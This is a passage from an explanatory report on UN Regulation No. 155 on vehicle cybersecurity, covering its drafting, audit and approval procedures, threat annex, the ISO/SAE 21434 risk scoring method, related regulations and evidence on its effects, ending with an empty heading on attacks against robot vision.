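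Without the trial, GRVA might have approved the text a year earlier, as Japan wanted. But auditors would have first encountered the ambiguities while deciding whether a company could sell its cars. Since most of the world's production was represented in the trial, few large manufacturers could later say the requirements had surprised them.

### Where the drafting got stuck

The task force missed its early targets. In August 2017 it planned to deliver its requirements in 2018. It submitted a formal proposal in November 2018, but the final text took about another 14 months.

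The hardest question was how long a manufacturer must support a car it no longer makes. FIA complained that the draft did not reflect its position on a vehicle's lifetime. Germany asked for lifetime provisions, and Spain worried that nothing guaranteed security over a car's whole life. OICA doubted that the 1958 Agreement extended that far. The UN secretariat answered with precedents, including emissions rules that already set requirements for vehicles in use. In June 2019 the British co-chair reported that the group had not reached consensus on how long support should last, so existing national rules would apply.

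Independent parts distributors feared that manufacturers would use security as a reason to deny other garages access to a car's data, and asked that approval authorities decide who could have access. France wanted to keep the repair market open but saw security risks in the distributors' proposal. OICA argued that access rights were not a cybersecurity matter. The adopted regulation leaves other laws to govern access.

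The European Commission wanted clear criteria for passing and failing, including for audits. Under mutual recognition, approval by one lenient authority could open every market to a poorly protected car. The drafters did not find a technical threshold. According to Niikuni, they set requirements for the competence of the test organisations because the regulation had no technical criteria. This was probably the only way to finish by 2020, but it left much to the judgement of individual auditors.

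### Did the Jeep hack cause the rule?

The timing alone might suggest that Miller and Valasek prompted the UN's work on vehicle security. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists, by title and date, 73 documents from the UN's automated-driving project in 2015. The first title to mention security is dated 2 November, about three and a half months after the Jeep demonstration. Papers on security from Germany, Japan and the Netherlands then arrived within two days of each other.

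However, titles are weak evidence, because a paper about automated steering may well discuss hacking. The subject was also already familiar in Japan. In 2017, the Japanese government's IT agency gave the task force a paper on vehicle information security dated August 2013, two years before the Jeep demonstration.

The people who ran the process gave several reasons for it. In 2019, Niikuni explained the need for a rule using the Jeep as his example of how attackers could misuse a car's controls. The underlying causes he gave were that computers now control steering and brakes, and that more services connect cars to the outside, which gives attackers more ways in. He also quoted a September 2016 statement in which G7 transport ministers recognised cybersecurity as an issue. The mandate that Handley set out in 2018 does not refer to any particular attack.

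In 2017, Guichard argued for immediate action mainly by pointing to WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disabled computers around the world that May. He asked his audience to imagine a similar attack on transport. WannaCry cannot have prompted the task force, which had already been meeting for five months, so his example is better evidence of how officials justified the work than of why they started it.

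The Jeep demonstration probably helped put security on the UN's agenda in late 2015, since the timing fits and a co-chair of the task force still used the case four years later. But the documents don't show that it caused R155. WP.29 had set up a group for automated driving before the demonstration, and it could hardly have written rules for self-driving cars without eventually dealing with security. Without the demonstration, the rule might have come later or as part of the rules on automation.

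### The United States keeps to guidance and recalls

The US took part in the UN work but did not adopt the result. NHTSA published voluntary best practices for vehicle cybersecurity in October 2016 and brought them to the task force's first session. By 2019 an NHTSA official was a third co-chair of the task force.

R155 did not fit the American self-certification system. When GRVA first discussed the drafts in 2018, the US representative said they would need changes to work under that system. The obvious alternative was a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, but no country with self-certification offered to sponsor one. In September 2019 the US praised the task force and again asked for a version of the technical requirements that would suit the 1998 agreement.

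In July 2015, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act, which would have directed NHTSA to write national cybersecurity rules. Congress did not pass it, so NHTSA had only its guidance and its power to seek a recall.

A recall can be quick once a flaw is public, as the Jeep case showed, and it covers cars already on the road, which R155's approval requirement does not. But NHTSA can use a recall only after somebody has found a flaw, and the possibility of a recall does not oblige a manufacturer to look for one. American drivers may still benefit from the UN rule, because North American manufacturers that took part in the trial also sell cars in markets that apply R155. A company that has built a CSMS for those markets has little reason to exclude its American models, although R155 does not require it to include them.

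### China writes its own mandatory standard

China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement either, but it chose compulsory certification. It had followed the UN work closely, commenting on the task force's mandate in December 2016 and submitting proposals two months later. In 2022, at China's request, GRVA agreed to hold a workshop on applying cybersecurity provisions under both the 1958 and 1998 agreements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

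The Chinese standard, GB 44495-2024, was issued on 23 August 2024 with an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to the title page of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024). It is one of three mandatory vehicle standards issued together, and the other two cover software updates and data storage for automated driving, according to *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Digital Policy Alert's *national standards for intelligent connected vehicles* confirms that all three have been in force since 1 January 2026.

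In November 2025 China's certification authority added GB 44495-2024 to the standards for compulsory product certification, which a car needs before it can be sold. IGARR's *China* (2025) describes the transition. At first, manufacturers could choose whether to have new applications assessed against the standard. Certificates issued under the old rules remain usable until a set deadline, after which certification bodies must cancel them. To get a new certificate for an already certified car, the manufacturer must have it put through any tests the new standard requires that it has not yet undergone.

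China's standard took effect ten and a half years after the Jeep demonstration and three and a half years after the EU began to apply R155 to new types. Manufacturers had 17 months to prepare after China issued the standard, compared with 25 months between the adoption of R155 and its first EU deadline. However, those that sold cars in Europe had already had to prepare for R155.

In July 2026, China's industry ministry asked for comments on three further standards, covering the classification of vehicle vulnerabilities, data security and vehicle chip security. Compliance will be voluntary, according to SESEC's *Three National Standards for Automotive Cybersecurity and Data Protection Proposed*.

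## What does UN Regulation No. 155 require?

Under R155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS) before it can obtain type approval for a vehicle. The certificate covers the company's processes, and the approval covers the design of a particular vehicle type. The consolidated text of January 2025 fills 30 pages of the EU's Official Journal, and nearly half of them contain Annex 5, a list of threats and mitigations.

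### The certificate for the company

The manufacturer applies to an approval authority with documents describing its CSMS and a signed declaration that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained". It must show that the CSMS covers development, production and post-production. Development runs until type approval, and production lasts as long as the manufacturer makes the vehicle type. Under UNECE's definition, post-production ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation.

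Paragraph 7.2 of the regulation lists the processes that the company must have. They must allow it to:

- manage cybersecurity within its own organisation
- identify risks to its vehicles, rate and treat them, and verify that the treatment is adequate
- test the security of a vehicle type
- keep the risk assessment current
- monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond to them, and check that existing measures still work
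- provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks

The monitoring must be continual and include cars that customers already own. The manufacturer must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting drivers' privacy. It must deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". R155 sets no specific deadline, though an auditor would be very unlikely to accept the nearly five years that GM took to update the Impala.

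The manufacturer must also explain how it manages its dependence on suppliers. According to VCA, a supplier cannot obtain R155 approval itself, so the manufacturer has to identify the risks each supplier introduces and pass on suitable security requirements, for example through contracts. VCA warns suppliers that these requirements may differ between manufacturers. In April 2026 the UK presented a concept for approving components separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

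The drafters failed to agree on how long support should last, and the long post-production phase still poses a problem. A CSMS must cover old cars until the last one is off the road, but the certificate lasts three years at most, and a company that has stopped making cars has little reason to renew it. In May 2026 Germany asked GRVA on what legal basis UN Regulations can impose duties after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer ceases operations.

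### How one authority conducts the audit

R155 does not prescribe an audit method, so each authority chooses its own. Italy's transport ministry set out its methods and criteria in July 2022. A team of two or three people, including experts in cybersecurity and management systems, spends up to six days reviewing the documents, five preparing the audit and five at the company. With the report and the remaining formalities, the procedure takes 21 days at most. The chair and the cybersecurity expert need at least 40 hours of training on R155 and the technical standard ISO/SAE 21434.

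The team gives each item on its checklist 2, 1 or 0 points. The manufacturer fails if any item gets 0. Otherwise, it passes if the average is at least 1.7, which requires full marks on at least 70% of the items. If the average is at least 1.4 but below 1.7, the manufacturer must take corrective action and undergo another audit, and if it is below 1.4, the manufacturer fails. After issuing the certificate, the Italian authority audits the manufacturer again at least once every 12 months.

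The European Commission wanted this kind of clear pass mark during the drafting, but Italy's does not bind authorities elsewhere. The score is also more precise than the judgements behind it, because two auditors may disagree on whether a process deserves one point or two.

### What the vehicle type needs

Once the manufacturer has the certificate, it can apply for approval of a vehicle type. Paragraph 7.3 requires it to identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover the individual elements, their interactions and any external systems they communicate with, so testing each component separately, as the Impala's suppliers had done, is not enough.

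The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle against the risks it has found, using "proportionate" mitigations. These must include every relevant mitigation in Annex 5. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must choose another suitable one. The manufacturer must also secure any part of the vehicle's computers set aside for software from other companies.

Before applying for approval, the manufacturer must test whether its security measures work. The car must be able to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an attack. Encryption should follow recognised standards, and a manufacturer that departs from them must justify its choice.

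Words such as "proportionate", "appropriate" and "sufficient" allow the regulation to cover both a trailer with one control unit and a car with dozens, and they still apply when techniques change. However, they leave an authority that refuses approval with no measured limit to cite.

### What the authority checks

The authority, or a technical service working for it, first examines the documents. They must show that the manufacturer has managed supplier risks, recorded its risk assessment and test results, designed suitable security measures into the vehicle, and provided for detecting, logging and responding to attacks. Suppliers may want to keep technical details secret, as they did with their source code in 2010. UNECE therefore requires enough information for a proper check, which the authority must treat as confidential. The authority must refuse approval if it does not receive enough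 information.

It then tests a vehicle to verify that the documented measures are in place. It repeats only a sample of the tests, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high. In Italy, the technical service normally brings in outside experts for this work. The ministry allows up to three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on the vehicle, within a procedure of up to 17 days.

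Sampling makes the official tests depend on the manufacturer's judgement, because a risk that the manufacturer rated too low is less likely to be in the sample. The authority can test other risks, but its staff would have only a few days to think of them, whereas the manufacturer has had years to study the design.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, which includes considering all the threats in Part A of Annex 5
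- left the vehicle unprotected against a risk that it had identified
- failed to secure the areas provided for other companies' software
- did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval

### After approval

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. The authority checks this information and can require the manufacturer to fix any measure that no longer works. Regular reporting suits cybersecurity because, unlike a brake's performance, a vehicle's security can get worse after sale when someone publishes a new attack.

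The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity or the documents supporting the approval. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or the change requires further assessment and perhaps another test report.

The authority must withdraw a company's CSMS certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements for it, and may withdraw it if the company's reports or its response to a problem are inadequate. UNECE treats the expiry or withdrawal of a certificate as a modification for the vehicle types that depend on it. Those types do not automatically lose approval, but the authority can withdraw it if they no longer meet the conditions. An authority may also withdraw an approval if sample vehicles fail to comply.

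R155 gives authorities no power to impose fines or recall cars, so they have to rely on other laws for either. Withdrawal of approval is a serious threat, because the manufacturer could then no longer sell new vehicles of that type where approval is compulsory. But an authority may hesitate to withdraw approval over a single late report or weak process.

### Keeping the authorities consistent

UNECE requires each approval authority to share its methods, including the minimum level it accepts for each requirement, to guard against lenient authorities. The authority must upload them in English to DETA, a secure UN database, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval using them. The other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot settle a disagreement, GRVA agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow.

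Each authority also uploads every approval and its supporting documents within 14 days of granting it, so that other countries can review them and object. This makes a lenient authority easier to notice, but mostly after it has granted the approval. Even comments on a new method may not arrive until the day the authority grants its first approval, because the two 14-day periods can coincide. The database is not public, so outsiders can't follow the process.

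A second weakness was that a manufacturer could obtain its CSMS certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. In March 2026 Germany reported such a case and said it created problems for assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK replied that a management system covers a whole company, and that requiring a single authority would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several. By May, however, the UK and four other countries were proposing that an authority refuse vehicle approval if a different authority had issued the CSMS certificate. The proposal was meant to make assessment more complete and reporting duties clearer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026).

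Vehicles built in stages complicate this proposal. If one company builds a van and another converts it, the two may deal with different authorities. In September 2026, OICA, CLEPA and the body builders' association CLCCR asked for guidance saying that the second company doesn't have to use the first company's authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Later that month, GRVA adopted a draft fourth supplement to clarify the regulation's scope. WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

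### The threats and mitigations in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5 lists 30 numbered threats in seven groups, with 67 examples. Part B matches them with mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C with mitigations elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Example of a threat | Corresponding mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Back-end servers | An employee abuses access rights | Controls that reduce the risk of insider attacks |
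| Communication channels | An attacker sends messages that seem to come from another vehicle | The vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Update procedures | An attacker fabricates a software update | Secure update procedures |
| Unintended human actions | Someone tricks the owner into loading malware | Users get only the access they need |
| External connections | An attacker uses a device plugged into the diagnostic port | Security controls on external interfaces |
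| Vehicle data and code | An attacker falsifies brake settings | Access controls that protect data and code |
| Remaining weaknesses | Developers leave a debugging port open | Good practice in development |

The mitigations are brief and mostly describe an aim instead of a technique. For example, systems must follow "security by design", and developers must follow cybersecurity best practices. A vehicle "shall" verify the messages it receives from outside, but manufacturers "should" consider ways to detect malicious messages on the internal CAN network, like those the Impala researchers sent in 2010. Annex 5 does not require authentication between control units, although a manufacturer that finds detection insufficient must add another measure.

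Paragraph 7.3 also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", so completing the list is not enough to comply. The CSMS must include a way of finding such risks. The regulation can therefore cover attacks that nobody had thought of in 2020. In practice, though, an authority can enforce the list more easily. If a manufacturer has skipped an entry, the authority must refuse approval, but for an unlisted risk it must first argue that the risk was relevant. Protection against a new type of attack, such as one on a camera's input, is therefore easier to enforce if the attack falls under an existing entry.

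UNECE can also extend the list. In April 2026, the UK suggested using Annex 5 to cover companies that operate driverless vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the new rules for automated driving, these operators may be able to send requests to their vehicles remotely, and an attacker who broke into an operator's computers could misuse this link. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but this doesn't cover operators because they are customers.

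### How ISO/SAE 21434 supplies the method

R155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't explain how to do one. Most of the method comes from ISO/SAE 21434. UNECE mentions that standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. Manufacturers may therefore use another method if they can satisfy the authority.

The standard follows a vehicle from the first concept to the end of support. Its seventh clause deals with dividing responsibilities between manufacturer and supplier, and VCA recommends it for meeting R155's supply-chain requirements. The central procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which has seven steps:

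1. Identify the assets, such as the software in a brake controller, and the damage that would follow if someone altered, disabled or disclosed them.
2. Describe the threats that could cause this damage.
3. Rate the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible, considering safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy.
4. Work out the paths that an attacker could take.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. One way is to estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker would need.
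6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party or accept it.

For the sixth step, a company can use a table or a formula. One formula that fits the scale is *R* = 1 + *I* × *F*, where *R* is the risk value, *I* the impact and *F* the feasibility. Impact is 0 for negligible, 1 for moderate, 1.5 for major and 2 for severe. Feasibility uses the same four numbers, from 0 for very low to 2 for high.

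Under this formula, very low feasibility always gives the minimum risk of 1, even if the attack could kill someone. Engineers can estimate the harm from a brake failure fairly well, but they may not know how hard an attack is until somebody tries it. A feasibility estimate can also become outdated, as when Miller and Valasek published their tools, which reduced the expertise others would need. The duty to keep the assessment current is therefore as important as the first rating.

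### A forged software update, from threat to monitoring

Annex 5 distinguishes four ways an attacker could get a car to install a false version of its software, such as its brake software. The attacker could interfere with a wireless update, interfere with an update that someone installs locally, alter the software before the update process begins, or steal the cryptographic keys that mark an update as genuine. A modern vehicle has more than 100 million lines of code, according to *Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Strandberg, Arnljung and colleagues, 2023), so neither the driver nor a garage could find the change by reading the code.

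The car has to check that a local update is genuine, because its owner may have no way to recognise a false one. When Fiat Chrysler mailed USB drives to Jeep owners in 2015, few owners could have told a genuine drive from a convincing imitation.

In the TARA, the engineers would rate the impact as severe because the brakes might fail. If the car had only weak protection, they might rate the feasibility as medium. The formula then gives *R* = 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, which is high enough to require action. These ratings are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

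For the first three forms of the threat, Annex 5 calls for "secure software update procedures", and manufacturers commonly use digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the car uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the manufacturer and hasn't been changed. If the engineers judge that this makes forging an update very difficult, they can lower the feasibility rating to "very low", which reduces the risk value to 1.

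A signature protects against only some of the four forms. The car will accept altered software as genuine if an attacker changes it before the manufacturer signs it, or signs it with a stolen key. The manufacturer must therefore protect its development systems and store its keys securely, which Annex 5 requires separately.

Before approval, the manufacturer could give a test vehicle an altered update and confirm that the brake controller rejects it, keeps the old software and records the attempt. Because the original risk was high, the technical service may well include this test in its sample. But no vehicle test can show whether an employee could misuse the signing key, so auditors have to judge that from documents and interviews when they assess the company.

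Once the car is on the road, the manufacturer monitors its logs. One rejected update may only be a damaged download, but hundreds in the same week could indicate an attack. If the company learned that someone had stolen its key, it would have to raise its feasibility rating for the attack to high, which gives the maximum risk value of 5. It would also need to replace the key within a reasonable time and report the incident to the authority, possibly before the yearly deadline.

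### Regulation No. 156 and genuine updates

Even a genuine software update can make a car unsafe, or change it so much that its approval no longer applies. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), which entered into force on the same day as R155, deals with this problem. According to VCA, it has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new types of car, van, lorry and bus whose manufacturers update approved features after registration, and since July 2024 to all new types of these vehicles. R156 also covers agricultural vehicles, which R155 does not.

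R156 has the same two-stage structure. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years, and then an approval for the vehicle type. The authority again tests a sample of the documented measures. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original text, vehicle approvals remain valid if the manufacturer's certificate expires. Under R155, an expired certificate can make their validity uncertain.

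The manufacturer must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system and work out which other systems an update might affect. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of these are type-approved, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for the change. The record must also confirm that the update passed its checks and that installation will be safe and secure.

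R156 links software to approvals through an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN Regulation. The identifier for the braking regulation, for instance, represents the software relevant to braking approval. An inspector can compare the identifier with the manufacturer's records to check whether the car's software is the approved version.

Under R156, a manufacturer applying for vehicle approval must submit documents showing that the update process is secure and that any RXSWINs on the vehicle are protected against unauthorised changes, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. R156 therefore overlaps with the update entries in Annex 5 of R155. The manufacturer must tell the user the purpose of the update, what it changes, how long it should take and which functions will be unavailable. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer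 must prevent the car from being driven until installation finishes. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded.

UNECE has since tightened the rules with amendments that became binding on 4 June 2026, because no country objected within six months (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156*, 2026). Under one interpretation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, manufacturers that update registered vehicles need an RXSWIN for each type approval they assess in the process, but not for systems they have no plans to update.

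R155 obliges manufacturers to fix security flaws, while R156 governs only how they deliver updates. The two can conflict. A fix for the brake controller may be urgent, but if it changes how the car brakes, the manufacturer must first determine whether the braking approval still holds and may need to have it extended.

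## What has the regulation achieved so far?

R155 has pushed several older models out of the European market and has probably changed how manufacturers organise their security work. It is unknown whether cars have become harder to attack as a result. No published study appears to compare attacks on approved and unapproved cars, and most of the records such a study would need are confidential.

### Older models leave the EU market

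In December 2023 Porsche said it would stop selling the combustion-engined Macan SUV in the EU. A spokesman said adapting the car to the new rules would cost too much, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). Sales were to end in spring 2024 so that owners could register the last cars before the July deadline. The Macan was one of Porsche's oldest models and would have needed a new electrical architecture, according to Motor1's *Cybersecurity Law Forces Porsche To Kill Gas-Powered Macan In Europe* (2024). Porsche planned to keep selling it in the United States.

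Press reports linked the withdrawal of nine models to the regulation. In July 2024 the market research firm S&P Global Mobility confirmed five of them: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi TT and R8. It estimated that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. At that price, withdrawing a model makes sense if it sells in low numbers or is near the end of production.

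However, $1 million is a small sum for a carmaker, and the Macan was Porsche's best-selling model. A new electrical architecture would presumably have cost far more. Porsche also had a replacement, the electric Macan it unveiled in January 2024.

The withdrawals still affected Porsche's sales a year later. Porsche reported that its 2025 deliveries fell by 13% to 66,340 in Europe outside Germany, and by 16% to 29,968 in Germany. Together, that is about 15,600 fewer cars than in 2024. Porsche gives the lack of combustion-engined Macans and 718s as one of the reasons, so the regulation probably explains only part of the fall. In Fortune, Hogg (2024) suggested that Chinese brands might benefit from the withdrawals. R155 applies to imported cars too, so any advantage would come from newer designs that need less adaptation.

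R155 can therefore keep a car off the market, which the UN's voluntary 2017 guideline could not. The Macan's withdrawal is weaker evidence that security has improved. Porsche withdrew the car because of the cost of compliance, not a known flaw, and the Macans already on European roads have the same electronics as before.

### Changes inside manufacturers

Every manufacturer with a certificate has a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), because R155 requires one. It is harder to tell how much this has changed the cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators reviewed a workshop on vehicle cybersecurity in September 2022 and noted that R155 had had its main impact through the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). But the EU had been requiring approval for only two months by then.

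S&P Global Mobility reported in 2024 that carmakers were building security into their designs from the start and moving towards more centralised electronics, which are easier to update. Carmakers were also unsure how much software to develop themselves. Those that developed it in-house faced the cost of hiring security experts and running their own centres to monitor for attacks.

Some of these practices predate R155. According to S&P Global Mobility, most carmakers began to consider cybersecurity in their designs around 2016, the year after the Jeep recall and four years before WP.29 adopted the rule. GM had already built up its security team by then. The regulation probably spread these practices to companies that would otherwise have put them off, but nobody has measured how much it added.

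### Flaws disclosed since 2022

In 2022 security researchers gained access to several manufacturers' internal systems through poorly secured APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. They could retrieve location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles, according to *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), a comparison of 16 standards and regulations. In late 2024 a leak at Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, exposed precise location data for about 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen, Audi, Škoda and SEAT.

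It is unclear whether any of these cars had R155 approval, but the dates suggest that many did not need it. In 2022 the EU required approval only for new types, starting in July, so almost every car on the road was exempt. The Cariad leak became public within six months after the deadline for existing types. Many of the 800,000 cars had probably reached their owners before that deadline.

Annex 5 does address this kind of weakness. It lists unauthorised internet access to back-end servers and accidental sharing of data from them, and calls for security controls against both. But UNECE defines cybersecurity as the protection of road vehicles and their functions, and R155 leaves the handling of personal data to privacy law. A leaked location history does not affect functions such as braking. The authority would also be unlikely to discover a badly protected server through its official tests,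 because it performs them on a vehicle. It would have to find the problem in the documents or while auditing the company.

Thieves have exploited a much older weakness by using cheap devices to inject messages into a car's internal network, which they reached through parts accessible from outside, according to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026). It is again unclear from the published accounts whether the stolen cars had R155 approval. Since Annex 5 does not require authentication on this network, a car could have approval and still accept such messages.

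### Who answers for the certificate

Approval authorities have reported several problems in applying R155, mostly about who is responsible for what. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their main unresolved issue in September 2022 was when one authority should accept a CSMS certificate issued by another, for instance when several brands share a project. In 2023 WP.29 adopted an explanation that authorities could recognise each other's certificates.

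When one authority certifies a company and another approves its car, the authority approving the car has not audited the company. In August 2025, Germany proposed ending this practice, seven months before it reported a case of such a split, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The industry associations OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR opposed Germany's idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026). They argued that several authorities would have to approve the same management system, and that the legal consequences were unclear if someone challenged a certificate. They wanted authorities to be able to agree to use each other's certificates and to record this in the approval documents.

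The UN task force discussed the proposal on 3 September 2026 without reaching consensus. GRVA still adopted an amended version later that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027. A vote in favour would restrict a freedom that WP.29 confirmed four years earlier.

### Cars that change after approval

R155 approves a design, but other companies may then turn a van into an ambulance or a camper. In July 2026 the UK sorted such changes into four cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs:

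- The new equipment poses negligible risk, or is a cyber-relevant device not made for vehicles.
- The device already has approval under a specific regulation, so the authority would need to approve its installation and renew the vehicle's approval.
- The device has no such approval, or it controls functions of the vehicle, so it would need its own approval as a component.
- The modification is invasive, or interacts with the vehicle in complex ways that the other cases do not cover.

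A draft amendment from May 2026 would exempt equipment with negligible risk if it connects only through an approved interface. It would also exempt ordinary domestic, business or industrial equipment that draws only power from the vehicle, such as a fridge in a camper. In September GRVA adopted a proposal to clarify the scope of R155 in this way, along with guidance on converted vehicles. The draft guidance would require a new approval after a conversion unless clear evidence showed that the original approval was still valid.

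These exemptions would let authorities concentrate on the changes that matter. But the exemptions depend on someone correctly judging that a device poses negligible risk, and a manufacturer may not know everything a device can do, as with the Impala's media player.

Software updates also change cars after sale. In 2025 Japan and the UK organised workshops on implementing R155 and R156, its sister regulation on software updates. Participants discussed how countries could reflect updates in registration documents and how to approve vehicles that several companies build in stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025). An action plan from that November notes that R156 needs administrative arrangements for showing that a vehicle complies when it goes on sale and at particular points later in its life. The plan includes a numbering system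 to account for software updates when authorities extend an approval.

These questions are about administering the rules. Answering them could help establish which software a car runs and who is responsible for it, but not whether an attacker could break into the car.

### Operators outside the supplier duties

R155's duties on supplier risks do not cover companies that operate driverless vehicles. In April 2026, the UK suggested a way to close this gap, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would identify the risks operators pose and tell operators the minimum security controls expected on workstations connected to the vehicles.

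Telling an operator what security is expected does not oblige it to comply, so another law or a contract would have to require compliance. At a session that ended on 1 July, the task force decided that the proposal needed further development. It did not discuss the proposal in September, but invited members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5.

### Does the rule only audit paperwork?

Because R155 relies heavily on audits, it could reward manufacturers for documenting good security even if their cars are insecure. Regulators recognised a version of this risk early on, when participants at the 2022 workshop warned that R155 could become less effective if Annex 5 turned into a checklist.

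The Macan is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. If documents alone were enough, Porsche could have written them and kept selling the car. Instead, Porsche concluded that it would have to change the car itself, even though R155 had an exception for older types. The authority also tests a vehicle.

But the tests cover only a sample, and the manufacturer's risk ratings influence what it includes. In November 2026 ud din and Ahmed argued that the usual ratings omit an important factor, whether the car would detect the attack. They simulated a lane-keeping system and compared several attacks by someone who already had access to the car's internal network. One attack used false sensor readings that closely resembled normal ones. It moved the simulated car 1.25 metres from its intended path, enough to leave its lane, and none of seven monitoring systems raised an alarm more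 than 2.4% of the time. Against four cruder attacks, the best monitor raised an alarm between 66% and 100% of the time.

The method in ISO/SAE 21434 gave all five attacks the maximum risk value of 5. All of them could cause severe harm and were easy to carry out, and the method considers nothing else. The proposed remedy is to add a factor to the standard's formula:

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*

Here *I* is the impact, *F* is the feasibility and *E* is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The hardest attack to detect has an *E* of 0.98, so its risk value is 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.98, or about 4.9. Replaying old messages has an *E* of 0.21, so its risk value is about 1.8.

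This would help an authority with only a few days for testing choose the attacks most likely to go unnoticed. However, detecting an attack does not stop it. Some of the cruder attacks moved the simulated car more than 20 metres off its path, so a lower rating is justified only if the car responds to the alarm in time. The experiment also covered only one function, and only in simulation.

The argument concerns the standard's scoring method more than R155. R155 does not prescribe that method, and it separately requires that cars can detect attacks. A manufacturer could add detectability to its ratings without waiting for the UN to change R155.

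In the same experiment, the researchers needed no confidential design data for their attack, which gave it a risk value of 5. If much the same attack had required such data, it would have been less feasible and its risk value would have been 3. This result is more troubling for any system based on ratings, because a manufacturer that assumed the data was necessary could have documented its assessment perfectly and still underrated the attack.

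### Managing risk or preventing incidents

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Overview of the recommendations on cyber security* (2019), the task force's British co-chair described the work to GRVA in June 2019 as a systems-based approach to managing security. He said it did not aim to prevent all cybersecurity events, specify technical solutions or list every risk.

A single hack doesn't prove that R155 has failed, because attackers adapt and a rule that demanded perfect security would stop the sale of cars altogether. But if no single hack counts against the rule, its supporters need other evidence that it works. One useful measure would be how quickly manufacturers fix flaws. GM took nearly five years to fix the Impala, and Fiat Chrysler knew about the Jeep's weakness for 18 months before it told the regulator. If manufacturers with a certified CSMS now typically took weeks, that would be good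 evidence of progress. Another measure would be the share of serious flaws that manufacturers find before outsiders do.

Manufacturers may already give authorities some of this information in their yearly monitoring reports, but R155 does not require anyone to publish them.

### Why outsiders cannot evaluate the rule

Anyone can check whether a particular car has R155 approval, because UNECE requires a mark with the regulation's number on or near the data plate. A researcher could therefore compare how often attackers succeed against approved and unapproved cars. But a simple comparison could mislead, because approved cars are generally newer and may have more external connections.

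To find out why an approved car turned out to be vulnerable, a researcher would need its risk assessment and test results. Authorities share approval documents through the DETA database, which contains about 153,300 approvals under the various UN Regulations. Apart from the authorities, only 20 manufacturers and four technical services have access, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Even the authorities may not have the whole file, because UNECE allows a manufacturer to keep supporting material itself if the authority can inspect it at the time of approval. An authority in another country that reads the file in DETA may see less than the one that granted the approval. The manufacturer must keep the supporting material available for at least ten years after production ends.

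Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of a car's highest risks and the measures against them would help an attacker, and suppliers want to protect their designs. But these reasons do not apply to aggregate figures, such as how many approvals authorities have refused or how long manufacturers usually take to fix a flaw. Because the US publishes recall reports, anyone can check how quickly Fiat Chrysler repaired the vehicles in its 2015 recall.

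## What have published attacks on the vision of AI-driven robots shown?

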